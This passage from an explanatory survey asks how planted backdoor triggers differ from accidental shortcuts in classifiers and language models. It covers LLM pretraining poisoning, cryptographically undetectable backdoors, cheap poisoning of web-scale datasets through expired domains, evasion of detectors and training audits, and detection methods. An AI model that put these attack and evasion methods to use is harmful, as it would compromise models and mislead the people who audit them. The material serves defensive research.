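Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied this in linear classifiers whose core features always predict the label correctly. They found that fitting more examples with core features alone takes larger weights. A classifier that uses the spurious feature for most examples needs core features only to fit the exceptions, so its weights are smaller overall. The classifier with the widest margin has the smallest weights, so it uses the spurious feature, much as Puli and colleagues' linear model did.

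Let $\rho$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything. If the spurious feature takes the values $-1$ and $+1$, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \ \le\ w_{\text{sp}} \ \le\ \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

If there are very few exceptions, $\rho$ might be 0.01, and the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature lowers an example's margin by twice the weight, here at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example whose margin was 1. If there are many exceptions, $\rho$ might be 0.9, and the weight is at most 0.11.

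How few exceptions count as "very few" depends on the feature. In Colored MNIST, colour contradicts the label in 10% to 20% of the images, and networks still rely on it. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs, almost all tinted blue and a few tinted green. The network's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when they tested it on green images only, even though they had assigned the tints without regard to the label.

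Their explanation is that each tinted image has a strong copy of the photograph in the channel that matches its tint and a faint copy in the other. Subtracting the green channel from the blue gives a normal picture for blue images and a negative for green ones. A network can learn to recognise cats from this difference, which works for the blue majority and fails on the green test images.

The drop occurred when 0.1% of the training images, about 20 out of 18,000, were green, and it was smaller when 10% were green. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that the exceptions must be much rarer here than in Colored MNIST to do similar damage, because this spurious feature is smaller in magnitude. It is much harder to tell cats from dogs using the difference between two channels than to tell red from green.

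Likewise, with the digits, a weak feature could keep its influence in the one-class and backdoor sets, which have no exceptions, but lose it in the skewed-colour set. A fair comparison of strength therefore has to keep the number of exceptions the same.

### Doses for language models

Language models allow a test at a much larger scale. In the first stage of their training, called pretraining, they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, larger models would be safer because they train on more text.

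Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase.

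The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every model size with 250. Success was measured by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. An increase of 50 already means visibly damaged text, and all of the models ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training across model sizes.

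The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in two other settings. In one, a backdoor made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present, and adding more clean data made little difference to the attack.

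A fixed count fits Khaddaj and colleagues' definition, in which strength depends on the number $k$ of examples with the feature. It is also compatible with the linear model above, even though the share $\gamma$ matters there. A trigger phrase that never occurs in ordinary text has no noise to obscure it, so $S$ is very large and almost any share is enough. The remaining requirement is enough training steps for the model to learn the response. Souly and colleagues suggest something similar, because attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, and so into fewer steps. Ordinary spurious features in text, such as a common word, also appear in documents that contradict the pattern. More data would bring more of these exceptions, so the fixed count probably doesn't apply to such features.

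Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the result to simple backdoors that cause low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found that the German backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. So the trigger's effect can depend on both the number of examples and when the model last saw the trigger.

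*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis by Mateos Salles (2026), studies LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model and trains small additional matrices. Mateos Salles inserted a single token, such as a date, into every training text of one class without changing the labels, which were correct. When all 25,000 test texts contained the token, the model put 24,686 of them in the class that had carried it in training. When the token was tied to the other class, the model put 24,488 there. Without any insertion, the model split the texts 14,003 to 10,997.

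So a redundant token can control a model almost completely, though the dose was much larger than in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The token appeared in every text of the class, so its absence also revealed the label, as with the watermarked sixes.

The strength of the same feature also varied with rank. When Mateos Salles put one token into half of the texts of a class, higher-rank models relied on it more. When the inserted tokens amounted to 10% of each text's length, a higher rank usually reduced reliance on them. For a small model on film reviews, the gap in accuracy between texts with and without the tokens fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was below one point at every rank.

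### Strong accidents and weak triggers

Triggers and accidental features overlap a good deal in strength, so strength does not separate them. A yellow ball works as a trigger for "tennis ball" even though nobody planted it. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier case in which a classifier whose training data included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background became more likely to answer "Tony Blair" for any image with a pink background.

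Planted triggers can also be weak. The 100 poisoned documents had no measurable effect, and a small patch on correctly labelled photographs often fails to make the model assign images to the target class. In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' clean-label runs, the trigger seldom changed the model's prediction, yet their calculation separated the images containing it from the clean ones almost perfectly. Each example containing a feature can therefore measurably change the margin even if the feature gives an attacker little control.

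Strong single-token features may be uncommon in ordinary text. Using film reviews and a set of multiple-choice questions, Mateos Salles measured how uncertain the label remains once you know a given token is present. Most tokens left the label very uncertain. But the measurement excluded tokens found in fewer than 50 texts, so it would miss a rare token that appears in ten texts with the same label. Such rare tokens may still matter, since in images a network can start to learn a pattern from three examples.

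An attacker who knew about the strongest-feature detector could use this overlap by planting a trigger slightly weaker than some natural feature of similar frequency, such as a rare breed. The detector might then remove the photographs of the breed and leave the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues would reply that the breed is the better trigger anyway. That is reasonable if a defender wants to limit what anyone could do to the model. It helps less if someone is already using the weaker trigger, because the person who planted it knows what it is and the defender does not.

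## The view that the adversary makes the difference

Security researchers distinguish backdoors from spurious correlations by whether an attacker is involved. Gautam and colleagues make this distinction because Clever Hans artifacts get into a dataset by accident, while a backdoor comes from someone who wants the model to fail. A shortcut such as the copyright tag stays the same when somebody publishes a method for finding it, but an attacker can choose a different trigger. In the formal setting that Khaddaj and colleagues use, the attacker sees the clean training set and can alter a limited share of the examples (1%, say), choosing which ones to alter and how.

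An attacker with this freedom will want a pattern that ordinary inputs almost never contain, such as the bright corner pixel on the MNIST digits, because a trigger that appeared by chance would cause odd mistakes that might reveal the backdoor. Nobody chose the copyright tag for its rarity, and it was common enough in the horse pictures that a heatmap of an ordinary test image exposed it. Heatmaps of ordinary images can't expose a trigger that is absent from all of them.

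The attacker also knows when the trigger will be used. A shortcut causes errors whenever an input happens to break the correlation, and enough of these errors may lead someone to investigate. A backdoor can go unused for a year until the attacker uses it to change a particular decision.

### Testing against an opponent who reads

Attackers can also respond to published defences, so a detector's past results are weaker evidence of how well it will do in future. Suppose a detector finds 99 of the 100 triggers that researchers have tried on it. The same result on accidental artifacts would be good evidence about the next dataset, because photographers don't choose their watermarks to escape detection. But an attacker can try many triggers on the detector and keep one that it misses.

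Write $d(t)$ for the probability that the detector finds trigger $t$. Tests on $N$ known triggers estimate the average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(t_i),$$

but the figure that matters against an informed attacker is

$$\min_{t \in T} d(t),$$

where $T$ is the set of triggers that the attacker could use. A high average puts almost no lower limit on this minimum. A detector of accidental shortcuts can also fail on a new kind of artifact, but nobody has selected the new artifact because the detector fails on it.

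Khaddaj and colleagues report that some defences rely on poisoned and clean examples being separate inside the network, and that attackers who planned for these defences have already defeated them. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further, describing most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label and other stealthy attacks. That is too sweeping for known attacks. In Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, a defence called Inverse Self-Paced Learning recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to clean-label attacks with distorted images. But Turner and colleagues had published that kind of attack before the defence existed, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

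Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, describe the field's history as a cycle of proposed attacks and defences in which neither side can offer a formal guarantee. The work they implemented broke this cycle in the attacker's favour.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could then sell applicants a service that slightly alters their details, such as the last few digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the bank could discover this by examining the classifier.

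They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One trains a classifier $\tilde h$ and also returns a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer, so that $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$ if the two classes are $-1$ and $+1$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm $A$ can tell $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier $h$, which means that

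$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, which in practice sets the key length. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$, and "efficient" means that $A$ runs in time polynomial in $n$. In the black-box version, $A$ can only submit inputs and see the network's outputs, while in the white-box version it also gets all the network's weights.

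For the black-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues add a check for a digital signature to an existing classifier. Computers use digital signatures to verify that a software update comes from its maker. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. If one part of the input is a valid signature of another part, the classifier gives the answer that the attacker has encoded in the input. Otherwise it behaves as before. This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In a simplified version of the check with $n$ bits, a given input passes by chance with probability $2^{-n}$, or about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$ for 128 bits. Someone who can read the network's weights may still notice the check.

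The white-box version has to hide the backdoor from that reader too, and it covers a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer that uses random Fourier features:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random from a bell curve, leaves them as they are, and trains only the weights $w_i$. A malicious trainer draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden regularity. The product of each $g_i$ with the secret key is almost always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to $x$ therefore moves every cosine by half a period, and since

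$$\cos\big(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)\big) = -\cos(2\pi t),$$

every term in the sum changes sign, and the answer changes with it.

To detect the regularity efficiently, an auditor would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had already proved that this problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in the worst case, which cryptographers believe is infeasible even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues built on that proof, and also constructed a similar backdoor for networks with a different activation function, using a different assumption.

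Recent progress in attacking lattice problems has not undermined this theorem. In November 2026 Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these problems much faster, in principle, than earlier methods. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm affects only lattices with extra algebraic structure, and other findings by Anthropic strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, the kind the theorem needs. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which they describe as unrelated to the lattice results. The signature-based backdoor doesn't depend on any particular signature scheme, so an attacker could replace one that turned out to be weak.

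Whoever trains the model can plant this backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The malicious trainer can use exactly the examples that the client specified and follow the prescribed algorithm, so the backdoor adds no mislabelled images to the data and no group of triggered examples whose strength a defender could measure. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can only contribute examples to someone else's dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through data would fail their white-box standard, because defenders can often use spectral signatures to find the poisoned examples.

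The white-box theorem is also far from covering the networks that people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas pretrained models have fixed weights and no such distribution. Collins and colleagues showed that the construction is at least practical to build, using only two standard Python libraries for numerical work. Their statistical tests on the weights and on the model's behaviour found no difference from clean models. The theorem predicts this result, but a handful of tests could have missed a difference that a better one would find. The guarantee comes from the proof about lattices, which the implementation didn't test.

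### A flaw for everyone and a flaw with a key

Even without a backdoor, small changes to the input can alter an ordinary classifier's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that anyone can potentially exploit this natural flaw, but that using their backdoor requires the secret key. Most triggers planted through training data fall between these cases, because only the attacker knows the pattern at first, but a defender could find it by search or an outsider could copy it from a marked image.

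Goldwasser and colleagues' lattice-based backdoor resembles an ordinary trigger more than the word "key" suggests, because the attacker adds the key itself to the input. Anyone who has seen an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then add it to any other input. Their signature-based backdoor avoids this problem because every new input needs a new signature. They left open whether one backdoor could both resist copying and stay hidden from someone with the model's weights.

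Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report another problem, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. For the 2022 lattice-based construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the advantage a key gives by the ratio between the best result an efficient outsider can achieve and the worst result the key holder gets. This ratio is below one for the 2022 construction, but exponentially large for a different backdoor that they built. For any input, the holder of the new backdoor's key can find a very different input to which the network gives almost the same output. In one demonstration, a network trained on pictures of clothing treated an ankle boot and its altered version as much more alike than two ordinary ankle boots.

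The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues is also harder to detect. If the first layer compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, the distributions of backdoored and honest networks differ by only about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring smaller factors. This difference limits how well any auditor can tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The result covers networks with many layers, but the first layer must be random and stay frozen during training, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much.

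Because a client may be unable to detect a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues also proposed a way to disable one without finding it. The client averages the classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of each input, so an alteration much smaller than the noise can't change the result. They acknowledge that this fails if the attacker knows the noise level in advance and prepares a larger alteration.

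### Whether intent belongs in the definition

One objection to defining triggers by intent is that the data don't record intent. The definition would put blue zeros from the scanner and blue zeros from the attacker in different categories, even though the files are identical.

Anyone who notices that a yellow ball moves predictions towards "tennis ball" can exploit that accidental shortcut, which weakens the claim that detectors of accidental shortcuts face no adversary. Suppose a dataset contains 50 usable shortcuts and a detector finds 45 of them. Someone who wants to fool the model will use one of the other five, so the detector's worst case matters here too. This adversary still has less freedom than one who plants a trigger, because they can only use shortcuts that the data happen to contain.

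People also plant triggers for harmless reasons. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes how dataset owners use backdoors to show that someone has trained a model on their data, and proposes watermarks that make most of the altered examples identifiable. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using their backdoor to prove who trained a model. The trainer reveals the secret, and anyone can verify it with two queries to the model. Under Gautam and colleagues' definition, a feature planted to prove ownership isn't a backdoor artifact, because the person who planted it doesn't want the model to fail. But the network learns the same kind of rule, and the owner, like an attacker, has reason to choose a mark that survives attempts to remove it.

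Intent is a poor criterion for classifying a single feature, but it is needed to judge how far to trust a test. A hospital that collected its own scans can reasonably rely on a detector's average performance, while a customer who receives a dataset from strangers should assume that any trigger in it has already passed the published tests.

### Provenance as evidence

Security researchers can also reply that provenance, the record of who supplied each example and when it changed, is evidence of intent even when the pixels show no sign of it. If all 180 blue zeros came from one contributor, that alone wouldn't show whether someone tampered with them, because a faulty scanner could also have produced them all. Tampering becomes much more likely if the images were white when people labelled them and turned blue a week later.

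This kind of change is possible because many large datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that some of the domains hosting these pictures had expired. Anyone who bought one could replace its pictures after the dataset's maintainers had collected them. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

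They recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. A mismatch shows that a picture has changed since the maintainers saw it, but not why. Website owners often resize, crop and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons, which also changes the hash.

The timing of an edit can be suspicious even when nobody replaces a file. Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but the snapshots used for training copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues recommended randomising the order, or holding new edits back long enough for trusted moderators to reverse the bad ones. Unlike the snapshot alone, the public edit history would show both the late edit and its reversal.

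*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) defines attacks partly by their dates. Each example has a birth date, such as the day someone uploaded it, and an attack has an earliness (how long before training it began) and a duration. These replace the number of poisoned examples as the measure of the attacker's budget. A defender could train one model on each month's data and combine their predictions by vote. An attack lasting two weeks would then affect at most two votes, however many examples it added. The approach assumes that attackers can't set the dates directly, though they can choose when to upload.

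Provenance can also cover the training process, where a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that a trainer could prove that the computation was correct, if the client supplied the random numbers or could verify them. They expected such proofs to take much more computation than the training itself. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system of this kind with lower overhead. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system keeps a signed record that the trainer can add to but not change, with fingerprints of the model and the data at every step, and it replays a random sample of the steps to check them. The verifier can see the model's starting state, but that alone doesn't rule out the white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues,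 whose random weights look the same as properly drawn ones. The verifier would also have to supply those weights or confirm that the trainer drew them properly.

The random replays work best against changes that affect many steps. If the system replays 1% of the steps, a trainer who slips undeclared documents into 250 steps has about an 8% chance ($0.99^{250}$) of escaping every replay. With 25 altered steps, the chance is 78%, so catching a short attack requires more frequent replays. The fast version also relies on the trainer being unable to forge or modify a protected program that signs the record.

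Attackers can also adapt to provenance checks. They can buy an expired domain that is already trusted because the dataset's maintainers accepted pictures from it. A training record shows which examples the trainer used, but not whether they were clean, so a model trained on a declared dataset with 180 relabelled blue digits would receive a valid certificate.

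## How to tell them apart in practice

Suppose an engineer notices that 180 blue images in a training set all have the label zero. Most published methods find such images but don't determine whether the blue is an accident or a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues treat finding poisoned examples as equivalent to finding strong features, so their detector flags the strongest feature whether or not somebody planted it.

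### Clustering heatmaps

Anyone who looked through enough heatmaps of horse photographs would eventually notice the copyright tag, but nobody can look through the heatmaps of a whole modern dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group similar heatmaps automatically, and Anders and colleagues adapted it to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their version handles one class at a time:

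1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the class, showing which pixels supported the label.
2. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most. This produces a graph in which similar heatmaps are neighbours.
3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph (its Laplacian) to give each image a short list of coordinates. Images from the same closely linked group get similar coordinates.
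4. Sort the images into clusters by their coordinates, several times over, with a different number of clusters each time.
5. Score how cleanly the clusters separate, and average the scores.
6. Rank all the classes by this average, and have a person look at the clusters in the classes at the top.

Heatmaps for the tagged horse photographs would be bright in one corner and heatmaps for the untagged ones would not, so the two groups should fall into different clusters.

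Step 5 uses Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them. If $x$ stands for an image's coordinates, $\mu_k$ for the average of cluster $c_k$ and $\mu$ for the overall average, the two spreads are

$$S_b = \sum_k (\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top, \qquad S_w = \sum_k \sum_{x\in c_k} (x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^\top,$$

and the separation along a direction $v$ is $v^\top S_b\, v \,/\, v^\top S_w\, v$. The method looks for the directions in which this ratio is largest.

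To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked by eye for artifacts in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good predictor of an artifact. In the other two groups it predicted artifacts little better than chance, because they were rare there, though even the bottom 20 had some. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect a class, but classes with low scores may still contain artifacts. The test was small and relied on the researchers' own judgement of what counted as an artifact.

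A separate cluster is not always an artifact. In the "swimming trunks" class, the two clusters that contributed most to the score were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the cluster of bare upper bodies ranked third out of 32. The score was high for all five networks that misread most coloured digits. But it was also high for the network trained with coloured 1s, though colour confused that network much less, and it was close to zero for the network trained with coloured 8s, which tended to answer "8".

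### Counting words and testing edits

In text, a program can simply list every word and count how often it appears with each label. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, did this with a statistic that earlier researchers had used to find accidental artifacts in language data. If $n$ examples contain a feature, a share $\hat p$ of them have the label $y$, and $p$ is the share of the whole dataset with that label, then

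$$z = \frac{\hat p - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}.$$

For blue and the label zero, $z$ is about 40 in the one-class set, 37 in the backdoor set and 84 in the skewed-colour set, which has no trigger and no false labels. A high score shows that a feature needs explaining, but not how it got into the data.

He and colleagues tested the statistic on four datasets: film reviews (SST-2), offensive posts (OLID), news topics (AG News) and pairs of questions and sentences (QNLI). They poisoned 20% of each training set in three ways, always changing the labels. One attack inserted rare words, another inserted a whole sentence, and the third rewrote the text to fit a fixed grammatical pattern. Their filter removed every text containing a grammatical pattern whose score was an extreme outlier, then did the same for words. They trained a language model on the remaining texts.

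Without the filter, each attack succeeded on at least 95.9% of marked test texts. The table shows the success rates after filtering. The figures in brackets are for a model trained only on clean data, which sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake.

| Dataset | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Grammatical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 9.0% (9.0%) | 3.4% (2.9%) | 29.7% (16.9%) |
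| Offensive posts | 32.8% (32.6%) | 37.1% (38.5%) | 59.3% (59.0%) |
| News topics | 0.7% (0.6%) | 0.7% (0.7%) | 99.5% (4.1%) |
| Questions and sentences | 5.6% (5.4%) | 5.2% (4.2%) | 19.1% (3.9%) |

The filter almost entirely stopped the attacks that inserted words or sentences, but it also discarded between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean texts. It failed against the grammatical attack on news topics because, although it found about 93% of the poisoned texts, the roughly 1,500 it missed were enough for the attack to work. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reports a similar problem with images. Spectral signatures found about 65% of the poisoned images, but removing the flagged images and retraining lowered the attack's accuracy by only 4% on average.

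Counting also can't show whether a model uses the feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) adds a test for that. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps patterns that are associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier gives that label too often to texts that contain the pattern but have a different true label. Finally, a language model edits the pattern out of a text while keeping its meaning, and a second language model checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the suspect label falls clearly, the classifier was using the pattern.

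MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs where the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten MNLI patterns that passed the statistical filter, the test confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither network relied on one pattern whose odds of appearing with its label were ten times higher than normal, so a strong correlation in the data is not always a shortcut.

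The test can also help to separate spurious features from core ones. In two sets of film reviews, the statistics flagged words that went with a positive or negative label at odds of about five to one. The test could be applied to 13 of these patterns and confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to recognise. When the edit changed the word but kept the sentiment, the probability moved by less than one percentage point on average.

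UNMASK can't screen artifacts or triggers that appear with only one label, because its screening step needs texts that have the pattern but a different label. With the 180 blue images, for example, there would be nothing to compare. A rare trigger might not reach that step, because the program samples 5,000 examples, and a trigger in 0.1% of the texts would appear in about five of them. Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that code can't express some shortcuts, such as a style or a topic. Their main experiments don't include planted triggers.

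### One study with both kinds

Gautam and colleagues tested one search method on both kinds of artifact. They used photographs of traffic signs in five classes and added a yellow square that looked like a sticky note. They put the square on 50% of the stop signs in one version of the data and 20% in another, keeping the correct labels. In a third version, they put it on 15% of the stop signs and relabelled those as speed limit signs.

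Their network learns ten prototypes for each class, which are small pieces of training images that it treats as typical, and classifies a new image by comparing it with the prototypes. They computed one heatmap for each prototype, or ten per image, and split the images into two groups using clustering methods that combine all ten. They compared this with SpRAy, using a single heatmap per image. The table gives the F1 score for the group with the square, which combines the share of marked images the method found with the share of its finds that were marked, and is 1 for a perfect result.

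| Training data | SpRAy, one heatmap | Weighted spectral clustering, ten heatmaps | Best of five methods, ten heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square on 50% of stop signs, right label | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Square on 20% of stop signs, right label | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Square on 15% of stop signs, false label | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The best method differed in each row, and an engineer would not know which to choose. The weighted method is the fairer guide, and it worked on all three. But it doesn't help classify the feature, because it finds spurious correlations and backdoor triggers equally well.

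SpRAy's uneven results are more useful for that purpose. Gautam and colleagues attribute its success on the relabelled signs to its heatmaps, which show evidence both for and against a label. In this experiment, the heatmap of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" showed the sign's shape and lettering as evidence against the label, so the image stood out from real speed limit signs. A correctly labelled stop sign with a square on it had no such contrary evidence.

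In the version with false labels, the network classified only 1% of stop signs with a square correctly, compared with 96% of those without. In the version with the square on half of the stop signs, it classified 100% of stop signs with the square correctly and 94.6% of those without. The study included no other signs with the square, so it doesn't show whether a correctly labelled square could make the network classify a yield sign as a stop sign.

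### Four checks on a suspicious feature

Once a search finds a group of examples that share a feature and a label, four checks can narrow down what the feature is.

**Do the examples look like their label?** A person can check directly for label conflict by looking at a sample of the blue images. An attacker could hide the conflict by also putting blue on some real zeros, but if half of the blue images have false labels, the chance that ten random ones all look right is about one in a thousand.

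When there are too many examples for a person to read, or the classes are unfamiliar, a model can check the labels instead. It needs to be trained without the flagged examples, since otherwise it would learn their labels, and the search needs to have found nearly all the examples with the feature. In the failed case above, a model trained on the remaining news texts would still have had the backdoor, so it would have agreed with the false labels. Training on trusted data avoids this, as does removing the feature before the model reads the example. Some caution seems warranted, because on sentence pairs chosen for being ambiguous, Ravuru and Srivastava's language model judge agreed with the human majority 80.3% of the time.

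Clean-label attacks pass this check when a person does it. But if the attacker has distorted the images, as Turner and colleagues did, a model might fail to recognise images that a person can. That difference could be a clue to an attack, because naturally blurred or half-hidden images should be hard for people too.

**Does adding the feature to other classes change the prediction?** Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by adding the copyright tag to a picture of a car. The test shows how much control the feature gives anyone who uses it, but a strong effect doesn't prove that somebody planted it. A weak effect is better evidence against a backdoor, because a trigger that doesn't change the prediction doesn't work on that network. The engineer may still have copied the wrong feature, for example by testing one word when the trigger is a whole sentence.

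The test also needs a control, because an unfamiliar colour can cause errors by itself. Adding a different new colour, such as green, to the same digits would show how many of the wrong zeros come from unfamiliarity.

**Does the feature go with the same label in trusted data from another source?** If so, the link probably exists in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, and the feature may even be a core feature that the engineer overlooked. If not, the link came from the way somebody collected or altered this dataset. This test can't distinguish a photographer's watermark from a trigger, because the answer is no for both.

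The second source has to be large enough. The blue images make up 1.8% of their dataset, so if blue were equally common elsewhere, you would need about 165 trusted images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one blue image. The second source also has to be independent. Ravuru and Srivastava note that text collections often share an artifact because their makers gave annotators similar instructions, so an artifact can appear in several collections without being part of the task.

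When the labels are correct, only one of the four kinds of evidence can help show whether someone planted the pattern deliberately: the record of who supplied the examples and when they changed. This record is also the most likely to be missing.

### The checks on the blue digits

The one-class set and the backdoor set each have 180 blue images labelled zero. The table below shows what an engineer would probably see in each. The second row assumes that a network trained on the 9,820 white images classifies white copies of the blue ones, and that it gets 98% to 99% of ordinary digits right.

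| Check | One-class set | Backdoor set |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the blue images | All 180 are zeros | None is a zero |
| A network reads white copies of them | About 177 are zeros | At most two or three are zeros |
| Blue added to other digits | Few to most become zeros, depending on the network | Almost all become zeros |
| Blue zeros in trusted digits from elsewhere | None | None |
| Origin of the images | Not in the data | Not in the data |

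The engineer can tell these two sets apart by looking at the digits. Adding blue to other digits isn't enough to tell them apart, because some of the networks that Anders and colleagues trained on correctly labelled coloured digits also followed the colour most of the time. But if the network classified only a few of the altered digits as zeros, the engineer could be fairly confident that the set was not a working dirty-label attack.

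How the engineer handles a mixed result matters more than the order of the checks. Suppose the blue images labeled zero do look like zeros, but adding blue to any other digit makes the network classify it as a zero. The correct labels rule out a dirty-label attack, leaving either an accidental correlation that became a strong shortcut or a successful clean-label attack. In either case, anyone who knows about the blue can make the network output zero.

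### Comparing an answer with trusted examples

The checks so far start from a feature that the engineer already knows about. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) proposes a test that starts from a single input and needs only the trained model and a set of trusted examples. It measures how well the trusted examples account for the model's answer to that input.

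The idea is that inputs which depend on the same parts of a model should react alike when those parts change. If a network recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a small change that damages its wing detector will raise the loss on every ordinary aeroplane. An image that the network calls an aeroplane because of a trigger should be unaffected. So the method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how the loss goes up and down on each trusted example. It does the same for the new input, using the model's own answer as the label. In the simplest version, the score for an input $x$ with the answer $\hat y$ is the average correlation with the trusted examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

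$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_{\theta}\big(\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta),\ \mathcal{L}(x,\hat y;\theta)\big).$$

A low score means the answer depends on something the trusted examples don't use. Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low scores for backdoors. A stealthy backdoor mustn't disturb the model's ordinary behaviour, so it should depend mostly on directions in which the parameters can change without raising the loss on trusted examples.

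They tested image classifiers with 25 combinations of attack and dataset, at a poisoning rate of 5%. Their measure was the defence effectiveness rating, which is

$$\frac{(\text{fall in attack success}) - (\text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2},$$

with a negative fall counted as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops every attack at no cost scores 1. Their best version for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. For their own method and the rival detectors of triggered inputs, they chose the cutoff that gave the highest rating. A defender who didn't know which inputs had triggers could not do that, so the ratings are somewhat optimistic. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average fell to 0.63, and the best existing defence had 0.59.

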